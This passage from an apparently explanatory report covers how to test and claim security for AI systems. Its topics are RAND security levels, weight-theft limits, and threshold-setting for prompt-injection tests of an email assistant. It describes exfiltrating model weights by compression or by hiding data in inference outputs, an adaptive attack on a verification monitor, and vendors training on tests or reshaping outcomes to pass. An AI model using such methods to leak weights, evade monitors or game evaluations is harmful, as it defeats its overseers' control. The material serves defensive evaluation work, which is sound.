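The experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The experts agreed more about which controls belonged on a list than about which ones mattered most, so an auditor who finds two controls missing can't tell from the list which gap is worse.

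In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing products and practices. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft specification for it, version 0.1, from a non-profit task force that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft concentrates on requirements that take years to prepare for, such as those for buildings and chips. Model weights would be kept in "weight enclaves", small isolated networks that each occupy a single site and are part of a larger network with no outside connections.

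Some of the draft's requirements include a test, such as the one that developers should test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, to check that the host computer can't access the chips' memory. Other parts are unresolved, so a developer that claims SL5 now is claiming to meet an unfinished definition. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, or whether long-distance links between sites can withstand an attack by a state. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort in the United States to reach SL5.

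### The objectives in the EU Code

Appendix 4 of the EU's Code of Practice also lists controls, but it pairs each one with an objective. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, providers should keep a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights, so that they can account for all copies. They should also harden the software with access to the weights, for example by limiting output rates, to reduce the risk of theft. Measure 6.2 lets providers replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective.

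Under this rule, a provider doesn't have to install a control that would do nothing in its set-up. How strict the rule is depends on how the objective is worded. If the objective is to account for all copies of the weights, an auditor can show that the provider has failed by finding one unregistered copy. "Reduction of the risk" of theft has no amount attached, so almost any substitute that helps a little would achieve it. The appendix includes some numbers, such as encryption with at least 256-bit security and a check of access rights at least every six months, but these describe the controls, not how long they would delay a thief.

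The controls are meant to achieve the provider's Security Goal, which does not have to cover state attackers. A provider can therefore complete the appendix without making any claim about its security against a foreign intelligence service. The appendix calls for regular outside reviews only if the provider's own expertise is inadequate, and the provider will usually judge that itself.

### Whether a completed list proves anything

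Critics of such lists object that a completed one shows how hard a company has worked, not whether it could stop a thief. RAND's own analysis supports them. The ways to steal weights are often independent, so spending more on software security doesn't make up for a badly guarded building. A thief could also avoid all the other protections by taking a forgotten copy of the weights from a poorly protected server.

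Supporters can reply that a list can at least be checked. An auditor can find out within a week whether copying the weights requires two people's approval. A theft by a state might happen only once in ten years, and the victim might never notice it, so a record with no known thefts is weak evidence of security.

Both sides are right, because the list is much more useful for refuting a claim than for supporting one. If a company lacks several SL3 controls and has nothing equivalent, that is good evidence that it falls short of SL3. If it has all of them, it has met the minimum that a group of experts thought necessary in 2024. The claim that a company has implemented every SL3 control is therefore testable, but the further conclusion that crime syndicates can't steal its model rests on the experts' judgement.

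### Threat-led tests in banking

Bank regulators face a similar problem, since they need to assess a bank's defences before a state-backed group tries to rob it. In 2018 the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a framework for testing financial firms with attacks modelled on those of real groups. Since January 2025, EU law has required firms selected by their supervisors to undergo such tests, normally at least every three years.

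An outside firm studies which groups would attack this bank, what they would want and how they usually work, and develops attack scenarios from its findings. The bank chooses from these scenarios, and a red team carries them out against the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. Only a small control team inside the bank knows about the test. The security staff responsible for detecting attacks don't know that this one is staged.

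If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a working password, so that they can still test the later steps. The testers record this help. Afterwards they report how far they got, the defenders report what they noticed, and the two sides go through the attack together. The supervisor receives a summary and a plan for fixing the weaknesses, then confirms in writing that the test followed the rules. This confirmation doesn't mean that the bank passed. The detailed findings usually stay confidential.

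An AI developer could adapt most of this. Suppose the intelligence suggests that a state would try to recruit an engineer. The testers could start with an engineer's account, since they can't lawfully bribe someone to get access. The developer could put a dummy file next to the weights, with the same size and protections, and the testers would try to get it out of the company. RAND already asks for an elite outside red team with access to the system's design and code at SL3, and for attempts to extract the weights at SL4. The developer would also need an outside body to act as the supervisor, since otherwise only the developer and its contractors would see the result.

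Such a test is almost worthless as a measure of how often theft succeeds. The formula used for the six pairs of testers gives an upper bound on the success rate of 95% after one failed campaign and still 63% after three, even if all three tested the same scenario. Twelve weeks is also short compared with a state operation that lasts years.

The test is more useful for single steps. It can show whether an engineer's account gives an attacker the access they need, and how many days pass before anyone notices. As with the email campaigns, a developer can multiply such results together only if the testers followed the same attack through every step. The time to detection is especially valuable because it limits how much an attacker can take. In an invented example, testers can move 100 megabytes of a one-terabyte dummy file out per day. If the defenders stop them on the ninth day, they have at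 most 900 megabytes, or 0.09% of the file.

### How fast the weights can leave

The nine days in that example are reassuring only because the outflow is slow. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the reason for limiting outflow. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker can't have stolen more than that. Unlike a low success rate in a test, this limit holds for attackers who are cleverer than the testers.

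Suppose that the weights take up one terabyte and that a thief can get 100 megabytes a day out without setting off an alarm (again invented figures). One terabyte is a million megabytes, so a complete copy takes

1,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000 days

or about 27 years. If the thief can compress the weights tenfold, or use ten such channels at once, it takes 1,000 days. With both, it takes 100.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, also account for the risk of discovery by assuming that the defender has a fixed 0.1% chance of noticing the theft each day. The chance that the theft goes unnoticed for *T* days is then 0.999<sup>T</sup>.

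| Thief's method | Days needed | Chance of staying unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| one channel, no compression | 10,000 | 0.005% |
| tenfold compression or ten channels | 1,000 | 37% |
| both | 100 | 90% |

Two tenfold changes turn a theft that would almost certainly fail into one that usually succeeds. The result for ten channels probably overstates the thief's chances, because it assumes that ten channels are no easier to detect than one. If each channel carried its own 0.1% daily risk of detection, using ten would make the theft faster but no more likely to escape notice. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits this effect. The 0.1% figure is also an assumption, which a threat-led test could help to check.

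A thief could plausibly compress a model tenfold, but how much performance it would lose is uncertain. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters by what they count as a factor of 16. After some retraining, its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. When they compressed a model with 7 billion parameters roughly tenfold, the score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, but they had retrained it on much less text. They expect larger models to compress better but didn't fully evaluate one. A careful defender should therefore allow for at least tenfold compression when setting a limit.

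Thiergart and colleagues build the limit into hardware at the edge of each weight enclave, so it holds even if the software fails and nobody notices the theft. The draft assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and calls for other controls where this isn't true. Larger transfers between enclaves would travel on encrypted physical media, which would also need guarding.

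The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work. The disagreement may partly reflect which systems they had in mind. A laboratory that uses a model only for its own research may need to send out very little data. A hypothetical public service that sends its customers 200 gigabytes a day would need a cap at least that high, and a thief who took over all of its traffic could remove a terabyte in five days.

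### A limit that researchers have measured

For a public service, the important quantity is how much of the outgoing traffic a thief could use undetected. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) estimates this for thieves who have taken over the server that runs a model and hide pieces of the weights in its answers to customers. One of the researchers works at Anthropic.

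Their defence reruns a random sample of answers on a separate, trusted computer. If the rerun starts from the same random numbers, it should produce almost the same text, apart from small differences caused by the hardware. Larger differences suggest tampering. The researchers tested the method on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and calculated the most information that anyone could hide in text that passes the check. The result therefore doesn't depend on how well a red team imitated the thief.

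For the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5% of the information in the output remained usable for theft, which would slow a thief down by a factor of more than 200. If a service sends out a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The answers are the only way out of the server, and nobody carries off the hardware.
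- The trusted computer and the logs are beyond the thief's reach.
- The thief can't predict which answers the defender will check.

If a real data centre violates any of these assumptions, the thief may be much faster than the calculation allows. Testing single steps could check some of them, for example by having a red team look for another way out of the server.

Rinberg and colleagues' threat model lets the thief choose the prompts, but their measurements used ordinary conversations. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, later found that the slowdown drops to between 60 and 118 times when the attacker controls the prompts. This would cut the 200 days in the example above to two to four months. An adaptive attacker can therefore change even a calculated limit if one of the numbers in it was measured on ordinary traffic.

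The limit also holds only if somebody acts on the warnings. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how to combine them. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) turned the earlier check into a simple alarm that goes off at the first highly suspicious word. It gave a false alarm in at least 98% of simulated streams of 250 honest answers, so security staff would soon have learned to ignore it. The paper's new method, which collects evidence over many answers, raised no false alarms in the same simulations, but it missed some slow leaks, including all those by the better-informed attacker on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such checks "can limit the exfiltration channel but cannot remove it".

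A limit on outflow protects only large assets stored behind it. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, where a limit at the data centre does nothing. Even under a limit, an attacker could extract encryption keys and other small secrets within minutes. A limit also cannot protect the research secrets that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied, some of which people can reveal in conversation.

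### What developers say about thieves

AI developers' policies show which thieves they plan to stop. xAI's framework mentions only "a motivated non-state actor". The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels, and recommends about SL2 for models that could significantly help people build weapons of mass destruction, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Of these levels, only SL4 is meant to stop state groups. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks at that level.

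In Anthropic's May 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, the standard for models with dangerous capabilities covered criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees. It explicitly excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, as well as insiders who have, or can request, lasting access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so anyone relying on these exclusions needs to check them against the current version.

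There is little public evidence that outsiders have tested any of these claims. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for independent testing by expert red-teamers, but the policy alone doesn't show that the testing took place. No developer appears to have published a report of an outside team's attempt to steal its weights that gives the team's budget, starting access and time to detection. Auditors also lack a common method. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked auditing protocols for AI companies seventh in importance among the things the field still has to develop.

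### A claim about the assistant's model

The provider of the email assistant's model can still make a precise claim about theft if it uses the version of the template that puts a floor under the attacker's cost. With invented details, the claim reads:

> An attacker with any skills and budget (A, B), who controls the servers that hold the current model (V) from the first day (S) but can't carry anything out of the building (X), needs at least 1,000 days (C) to get a complete copy out (O). The weights take up one terabyte, and the provider assumes the attacker can compress them tenfold. Hardware limits all outgoing traffic to 100 megabytes a day. In September 2026 (D), an outside firm confirmed the limit by trying to send random data past it (T).

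The claim doesn't have to specify an attacker's budget because the limit is the same for an amateur and an intelligence service. Using ten channels wouldn't help the attacker either, since the limit applies to all traffic combined. A buyer can dispute the compression factor or ask who checks people's bags for storage devices when they leave.

The provider also has to run its business within the limit. Brown and colleagues estimate that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. At that rate, 100 megabytes is enough for about 3,300 users. That would suit a provider serving a few dozen companies with 50 employees each, but one with millions of customers would have to raise the limit and rely on checking its outgoing text.

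## Setting the pass mark and reading the result

The provider's claim about stolen weights has a threshold of 1,000 days, but the email assistant's claim still lacks one. The testers know which probability to measure, and the company has to set its highest acceptable value before the test, because a company that has already paid for a product can find reasons to accept almost any result.

Earlier examples used 1% for the hijacking step, mainly because it is a round number. Whether 1% is low enough depends on how many campaigns the assistant will face and how much damage each theft does.

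### From one campaign to a year of thefts

At a hijacking rate of 1%, the whole chain in the invented example succeeds in 0.36% of campaigns. Suppose the vendor has 1,000 customers with 50 employees each, and every mailbox receives one campaign a year. The expected number of thefts is

50,000 × 0.0036 = 180 a year

A rate that sounded strict for one mailbox therefore produces a theft every two days somewhere among the vendor's customers. The company has 50 mailboxes, so it can expect 0.18 thefts a year, or one every five or six years.

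To turn this into a pass mark, the company works backwards from the loss it can accept. Let *N* be the number of mailboxes, *a* the campaigns per mailbox each year, *r* the combined probability of the other steps (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36), *H* the harm from one theft and *L* the highest acceptable yearly loss. The hijacking rate *h* must then satisfy

h ≤ L / (N × a × r × H)

If a theft costs EUR 200,000 and the company accepts an expected loss of EUR 20,000 a year (both figures are invented), it can tolerate 0.1 thefts a year, and *h* must be at most 0.56%. The next table keeps the limit of 0.1 thefts and varies the number of mailboxes. Its last column shows how many campaigns must be run, with every one failing, to support the pass mark with 95% confidence.

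| Mailboxes | Expected thefts a year at h = 1% | Highest acceptable h | Campaigns needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.56% | about 540 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 0.028% | about 10,800 |
| 50,000 | 180 | 0.00056% | about 540,000 |

The choice between the first row and the last depends on whether harm is counted per customer or across all customers. If each of the 1,000 customers considers only its own risk, each can accept 0.56%, but together they will suffer about 100 thefts a year. A regulator, or an insurer that covers them all, would want a much stricter pass mark.

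Nobody is likely to run 540,000 campaigns, which would take 10.8 million emails. When a mark is too strict to test, it is better to change one of the other numbers in the formula. The vendor could reduce *r* by blocking all outgoing files that the user hasn't approved, or customers could reduce *H* by keeping their most sensitive folders out of the assistant's reach.

The least certain number is usually *a*, and if the company's guess is ten times too low, its pass mark is ten times too lax. The formula makes the mark too strict when the group steals the same file several times, since later copies do little extra harm. With 50 mailboxes and a 0.36% chance of theft at each, the chance of at least one theft is 16.5% if the mailboxes are independent, but only 0.36% if a campaign works either everywhere or nowhere. If only the first theft counts, the expected loss is between EUR 720 and EUR 33,000,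 compared with EUR 36,000 if every theft counts.

### Other ways to choose the mark

A company that can't estimate its losses could use a risk it already accepts as a baseline, such as the risk from employees who handle their own mail. Employees still read their mail when the company adds the assistant, so attackers gain a second route, and the fair comparison is between the company's total risk with the assistant and without it. Suppose fraudsters who write directly to an employee get the file in 2% of campaigns (an invented figure). If they can also try the assistant, where their chance is 0.36%, and the two routes are independent, their overall chance rises to about 2.35%.

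Comparing the assistant with last year's version avoids this problem, but the company may have accepted last year's version before anyone measured it.

A third option is to require the best result anyone has achieved. In the Gray Swan results described earlier, that was 2.0% within 15 tries, for Claude Opus 5. This mark is achievable, and it stops a vendor from settling for mediocre protection. But the best available product may be too weak for a company with a lot to lose, or better than a small company needs. The mark also changes whenever somebody invents a better attack.

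Safety regulators often use a principle called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", which combines cost with what is achievable. Under ALARP, a company keeps reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost far more than it saves. If a second filter would save EUR 9,000 a year in expected losses and costs EUR 3,000, the company should buy it even if the assistant already meets its pass mark. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* cites work on ALARP when discussing how to judge which controls are "appropriate" under the Act and how much risk may remain.

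For the email assistant, expected loss is the best starting point because it is the only one of these methods that uses the number of mailboxes. The company rounds 0.56% down to a pass mark of 0.5%, which corresponds to 0.09 expected thefts a year and an expected annual loss of EUR 18,000.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to filter job applications, but probably not ordinary email assistants. Under Article 15(5), high-risk systems must be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. This is close to a legal definition of resistance to third-party manipulation, but it doesn't specify the attacker's skill or resources, or how often an attack may succeed.

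The Article requires technical solutions to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". A provider could reasonably read this as a reason to base its pass mark on exposure and harm, since the circumstances differ between 50 mailboxes and 50,000.

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

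The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard, prEN 18282, to explain how providers can meet Article 15(5). CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the May 2026 draft, aims to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security measure achieves its goal, but states that it doesn't guarantee protection against all possible attacks. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure instead, as long as it justifies the change in its documentation.

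The draft's headings show how much of a testable claim it covers:

| Part of the claim | Headings in the draft | What the headings leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Actor, access and budget | attacker knowledge assumptions (11.5.4) | the attacker's people, time, money and number of tries |
| Step | types of attack, such as data poisoning, each with measures to prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control | where an attack starts and ends |
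| Pass mark | acceptance criteria (11.9) | any particular number |
| Version and date | life cycle triggers (11.2) | how long a result stays valid |

The clause on acceptance criteria shares a single page with two clauses on testing and the start of the chapter on documentation. That leaves room for a rule on how providers should choose thresholds, but hardly for a threshold for each kind of attack. Threats to generative AI take up about a page, compared with more than four for data and model poisoning. Checking the full wording requires buying the draft, which Germany's standards body sells from EUR 149.80, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

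The draft's definition of indirect prompt injection requires the attacker to be trying to influence an AI system's behaviour "contrary to its intended use". This sensibly excludes the customer who asks for a delivery date, because answering customers is part of the assistant's intended use. The definition works less well for the printer page, which it could also exclude because recommending a printer is an intended use too.

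The Serbian standards institute (ISS, 2026) lists a 12-week ballot on the draft, opening on 7 May 2026. A June catalogue entry for the CEN-CENELEC draft gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. Even after publication, providers get a legal benefit from following the standard only once the EU cites it in its Official Journal. A provider that follows it is then presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

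Missing thresholds could take some time to be added. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary shortcut for AI standards. If the first ballot is positive, the bodies can skip the final vote and deal with the comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, a national body that asked for clearer acceptance criteria in 2026 might have to wait for the second edition.

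The United States measures hijacking but has no comparable pass mark. CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, reports that DeepSeek's models remained easier to hijack than leading American ones, and that more capable models weren't always more secure. Buyers can use such comparisons to choose between models, but CAISI doesn't specify how low the attack success rate must be for an agent to be safe enough to use.

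### Reading a pass and a failure

The test described earlier had 300 runs, which is too few to support a pass mark of 0.5%, so the company runs each of the six campaigns 100 times instead of 50. If none of the 600 runs succeeds, the testers have shown, with 95% confidence, that the average success rate of these campaigns is below 0.5%.

A single success means that the assistant has failed the test, but it doesn't mean that the rate is above 0.5%. The best estimate would be 1 in 600, or 0.17%, with an upper bound of about 0.8%. At a true rate of exactly 0.5%, the testers would expect three successes, and seven or more would occur less than 5% of the time. The results therefore fall into three groups:

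| Successes in 600 runs | What the company can conclude about these campaigns |
|---|---|
| 0 | the rate is below 0.5% |
| 1 to 6 | the test can't settle whether the rate is above or below 0.5% |
| 7 or more | the rate is above 0.5% |

An assistant with a true attack success rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the pass mark, has only a 55% chance of passing a test that allows no successful attacks in 600 runs. Planning about 950 runs and allowing one successful attack would raise that chance to 75%.

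The pass applies to six campaigns, and up to 39% of similar pairs could still write one that works. If such a campaign got the file almost every time, and one group attacked the company each year, the expected loss could be as high as

0.39 × EUR 200,000 = EUR 78,000

That is more than four times the figure the pass mark is based on. Testing twelve pairs instead of six would lower the 39% to 22%. A company that can't accept the remaining uncertainty gains more by removing the assistant's access to its most valuable files than by running the same six campaigns again.

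### Herley's argument

Cormac Herley argued in *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) that this kind of gap exists throughout computer security. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because an untried attack might still work.

Herley argues mainly against advice that certain defences are necessary. Suppose an expert tells the company that no email assistant is secure without a second filter. To refute this, someone would have to find a secure assistant without a second filter, but no observation can establish that an assistant is secure. A new attack can justify adding a defence, but nothing can justify removing one, so lists of required defences tend to grow and nobody has a sound way to rank the defences on them.

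A bounded claim can be refuted. If the company claims that a particular pair of fraudsters succeeds in at most 0.5% of campaigns, seven successes in 600 runs are good evidence against it. Claims that a defence is necessary can also be refuted. For example, "The second filter is necessary to keep the rate below 0.5%" is false if the rate stays below 0.5% without the filter. To test this, the testers would need to write new campaigns, since they may have weakened the old ones to get past the filter. If the new campaigns also fail, the company has some evidence that it doesn't need to pay for the filter.

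Herley's argument still holds when people call a system "secure" without specifying an attacker or a number, as most vendors do. The reply works because its claim is limited to a specific attacker. The company may be able to do without the filter against two fraudsters and still need it against ten professionals.

Cryptographers have made bounded claims for decades, and *Towards Foundational Security Metrics* (Mansourzadeh and Somayaji, 2024) describes how such claims weaken over time. Cryptographers usually assume that attackers know exactly how an encryption method works but have limited computing power. DES, an old American encryption standard, has a 56-bit key, so an attacker has to search at most 2<sup>56</sup> keys, or about 72 million billion. Searching them all at a billion keys per second (an invented speed) would take one machine 834 days and 1,000 machines 20 hours. DES became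 insecure as computing got cheaper, although the method hadn't changed.

Users of DES could calculate how many keys an attacker had left to try, but nobody can count the emails that might hijack an assistant, so 600 failed attempts don't rule out a known share of them. Mansourzadeh and Somayaji conclude that security depends on what attackers know, and that existing metrics capture only narrow parts of it. They propose two broader metrics based on how attackers reuse knowledge, but acknowledge that nobody can calculate them in practice. A narrow, measured figure is more useful to a buyer, provided it is dated.

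### Judging the developer instead of the product

Some specialists would rather assess how a company builds its systems. *No Security Meter for AI* (Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, 2026) makes this case, and the security writer Bruce Schneier recommended it in *On AI Security* (2026).

The institute argues that benchmarks measure narrow performance and that publishing a benchmark contaminates it, because developers can then train on it. It cites UC Berkeley researchers who got near-perfect scores on eight prominent AI agent benchmarks without completing any tasks. Gary McGraw, one of the institute's founders, told Fortune (2026) that current benchmarks tend to measure how well AI systems do security work. A model that is good at finding flaws in other people's software may still be easy to hijack.

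The institute compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when specialists concentrated on one kind of programming error and on trying to break into finished products. Over the following decades, they began to examine source code and designs, and then to measure how companies develop software. The best-known such measure, the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), records the security activities companies carry out. The institute expects a similar approach to work for AI, but thinks even this won't produce a direct measure of how secure a system is.

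Its criticism is fair for public benchmarks, but weaker for the email assistant's test, in which new testers write campaigns that the vendor hasn't seen. Process does matter for attacks that nobody has tried. A vendor that reviews every new tool before release may catch weaknesses that six pairs of testers would miss, and will probably be quicker to fix the ones the testers do find.

However, a count of activities doesn't show whether they work. Black Duck, which publishes BSIMM, explains that every activity is in the model because multiple organisations perform it, so an activity could be included even if it stops no attacks. *A Security Practices Evaluation Framework* found little published evidence that the usual development practices are effective. It therefore proposed recording both how closely a team follows each practice and how secure the resulting software is. Showing that a good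 process produces secure products requires the second measurement, which for the email assistant means a test like this one.

A process measure also misses what happens after the sale, when even a careful vendor can't prevent a customer from switching off the approval step. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* reports on a review of 100 AI agents in which the same platform could score very differently depending on the build. The differences were sometimes larger than those between whole classes of agents.

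Process evidence is most useful for supporting the part of a claim that the test can't cover. If two assistants both had no successful attacks against them in 600 runs, the company should prefer the one whose vendor finds and fixes its own mistakes. An assistant that failed the test should still fail, however good its process evidence is.

### How a result goes stale

A security result can become wrong when the product changes, attackers learn something, or the vendor adapts to the test, and each of these usually leaves a sign.

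| What happens | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates the model | a new version number, or different answers to a fixed set of requests | run the old campaigns at once, then repeat the full test |
| The assistant gets a new tool | a new entry in the agent wrapper's list of tools | check whether the tool opens another way out, revise the outcome if it does, and repeat the full test |
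| Someone publishes a new attack | it works on a similar product | try it on the assistant within days, and give it to the next testers |
| The vendor trains on the test | old campaigns fail while new ones of similar quality succeed | discard the old campaigns and hire new testers |
| The vendor adapts to the wording of the outcome | more unapproved drafts or shared links for outside addresses | count these events and revise the outcome |

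The last of these can happen without any dishonesty. Saved drafts don't count as the outcome, so a vendor could bring the success rate down to zero by making the assistant save drafts instead of issuing send calls, while the assistant still attaches the confidential file to a message for the group. The change may be a real improvement if employees read their drafts carefully, and almost worthless if they send them without looking.

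Training on the test is harder to recognise, because new campaigns may also succeed due to better testers or newer techniques. Suppose the old campaigns never succeed against the updated assistant, but new ones succeed in 8% of runs. The testers can also run the new campaigns against the previous version. If the success rate is 8% there too, the update has probably taught the assistant to resist only the old campaigns. If it is 25%, the update has also given the assistant some protection against new ones.

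Rerunning old campaigns is a quick check, useful mainly because a successful attack shows that something has gone wrong. Another 600 failed attacks don't extend the security claim, because attackers have had time to learn and the vendor may have seen the emails.

Standards bodies already require some retesting. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets minimum requirements for AI systems that companies intend to deploy. According to AI News, it calls for renewed security testing after a major update and requires operators to check their logs for gradual changes in behaviour that might indicate a breach. The review of 100 agents recommends an audit every quarter. It also warns that a class of product may have few known flaws only because nobody has looked for them yet.

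A full test every quarter would be expensive. Six pairs working for two weeks take 960 hours. At invented prices of EUR 100 an hour and EUR 5,000 for each pair's equipment and services, one test costs EUR 126,000. That is seven times the yearly loss of EUR 18,000 on which the company's pass mark is based, so a company with 50 employees shouldn't pay for it alone. If the vendor's 1,000 customers share the cost, each pays EUR 126 per test. The customers should choose the testers together, because the vendor could pick the least demanding ones.

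An invented rule for the email assistant is:

The result expires six months after the test date, or immediately if the vendor changes the model, the tools, the filters or the approval settings. After such a change, the old campaigns must also fail against the new version before it reads real mail. New testers then repeat the full test within a month. The result also expires on the day someone confirms that a published attack works on the assistant.

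The company takes a risk by relying on old campaigns during the month's delay, but otherwise it would have to postpone every update, including those that fix weaknesses.

### The completed claim for the email assistant

All the parts can now go into the template. The claim assumes that the assistant passed, and every detail is invented.

> Two people who make their living from email fraud and have no special training in AI (**A**) have no account at the company and no inside help, and can see nothing of the assistant except any emails it sends them (**X**). They have two weeks, EUR 5,000, published attacks and any AI tool sold to the public, and send at most 20 emails to a mailbox (**B**). The attack starts when an email's text enters the model's input (**S**). It succeeds if the assistant issues a call to send a marked file to an outside address without the user's prior approval for that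 file and address (**O**). Against build 4.2, with the tools, filters and settings listed in the test report (**V**), the testers' campaigns succeed at most 0.5% of the time (**p**). Six pairs of testers each wrote one campaign, and a program ran each campaign 100 times with requests the testers hadn't seen. None of the 600 runs succeeded (**T**). The test ended on 1 October 2026 (**D**).

The company should publish its claim with the 39% bound for similar pairs, the share of the employee's tasks that the assistant completed, and the result for each kind of request. With 200 runs for each of the three kinds, the bound for each kind is about 1.5%, so the company can't claim 0.5% for summaries alone.

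The new claim is longer and more modest than "Our assistant is robust against prompt injection", but another testing firm could repeat the test and refute it.

### A published claim in the same form

Researchers for the second-quarter 2026 edition of the AI Risk Quadrant scored each AI agent on its attack surface (how many ways in an attacker has), its blast radius (how much damage a hijacked agent could do) and its defences. Help Net Security reported the review under a headline saying that only 11% of AI agents pass a security bar, which makes the scores sound like test results. In the review, 98% of the agents combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to act on the outside world. The email assistant also has all three.

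| Part of the template | In the published claim | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Actor A | – | the attacker's skills and number of people |
| Access X | can put a document, web page, ticket or email in front of the agent | what the attacker sees of the result |
| Budget B | – | time, money and number of tries |
| Step S | – | where the attack starts and ends |
| Outcome O | a hostile document takes over the agent | an event that a tester could observe |
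| Version V | 100 commercial and publicly available agents | the build and settings of each |
| Probability p | – | how often an attack succeeds |
| Test T | researchers score each agent's design and defences | an attack on the agents |
| Date D | second quarter of 2026 | the day of each assessment |

Written in the same form as the assistant's claim, it reads:

In the second quarter of 2026 (D), researchers scored 100 agents on their attack surface, blast radius and defences, and placed 11% of them in the group with a large attack surface and strong defences. The attacker can put content in front of an agent (X) and may take it over. The researchers don't state any specific attack (T), who the attacker is (A), how much time and money they have (B), where they start (S), what observable event counts as a takeover (O), how likely a takeover is (p) or which builds were scored (V).

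The 11% is a share of agents, so it can't serve as *p*. It also isn't quite the share that "pass", because an agent with strong defences and a small attack surface would be in a different group and wouldn't count towards the 11%, although it might be safer than any agent that does.

The review is still useful for deciding what to ask a vendor. Its researchers found independent evidence for only 17% of the defences they credited. They counted public sources as independent evidence, even if those sources didn't include a test. They also estimate that running an agent's tools in an isolated environment cuts the remaining risk by a factor of about 2.6. That factor comes from their scoring model, so a buyer shouldn't expect 2.6 times fewer successful attacks. To measure the real reduction, the researchers would have to choose an attacker and run the same campaigns against an agent with and without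 isolation.
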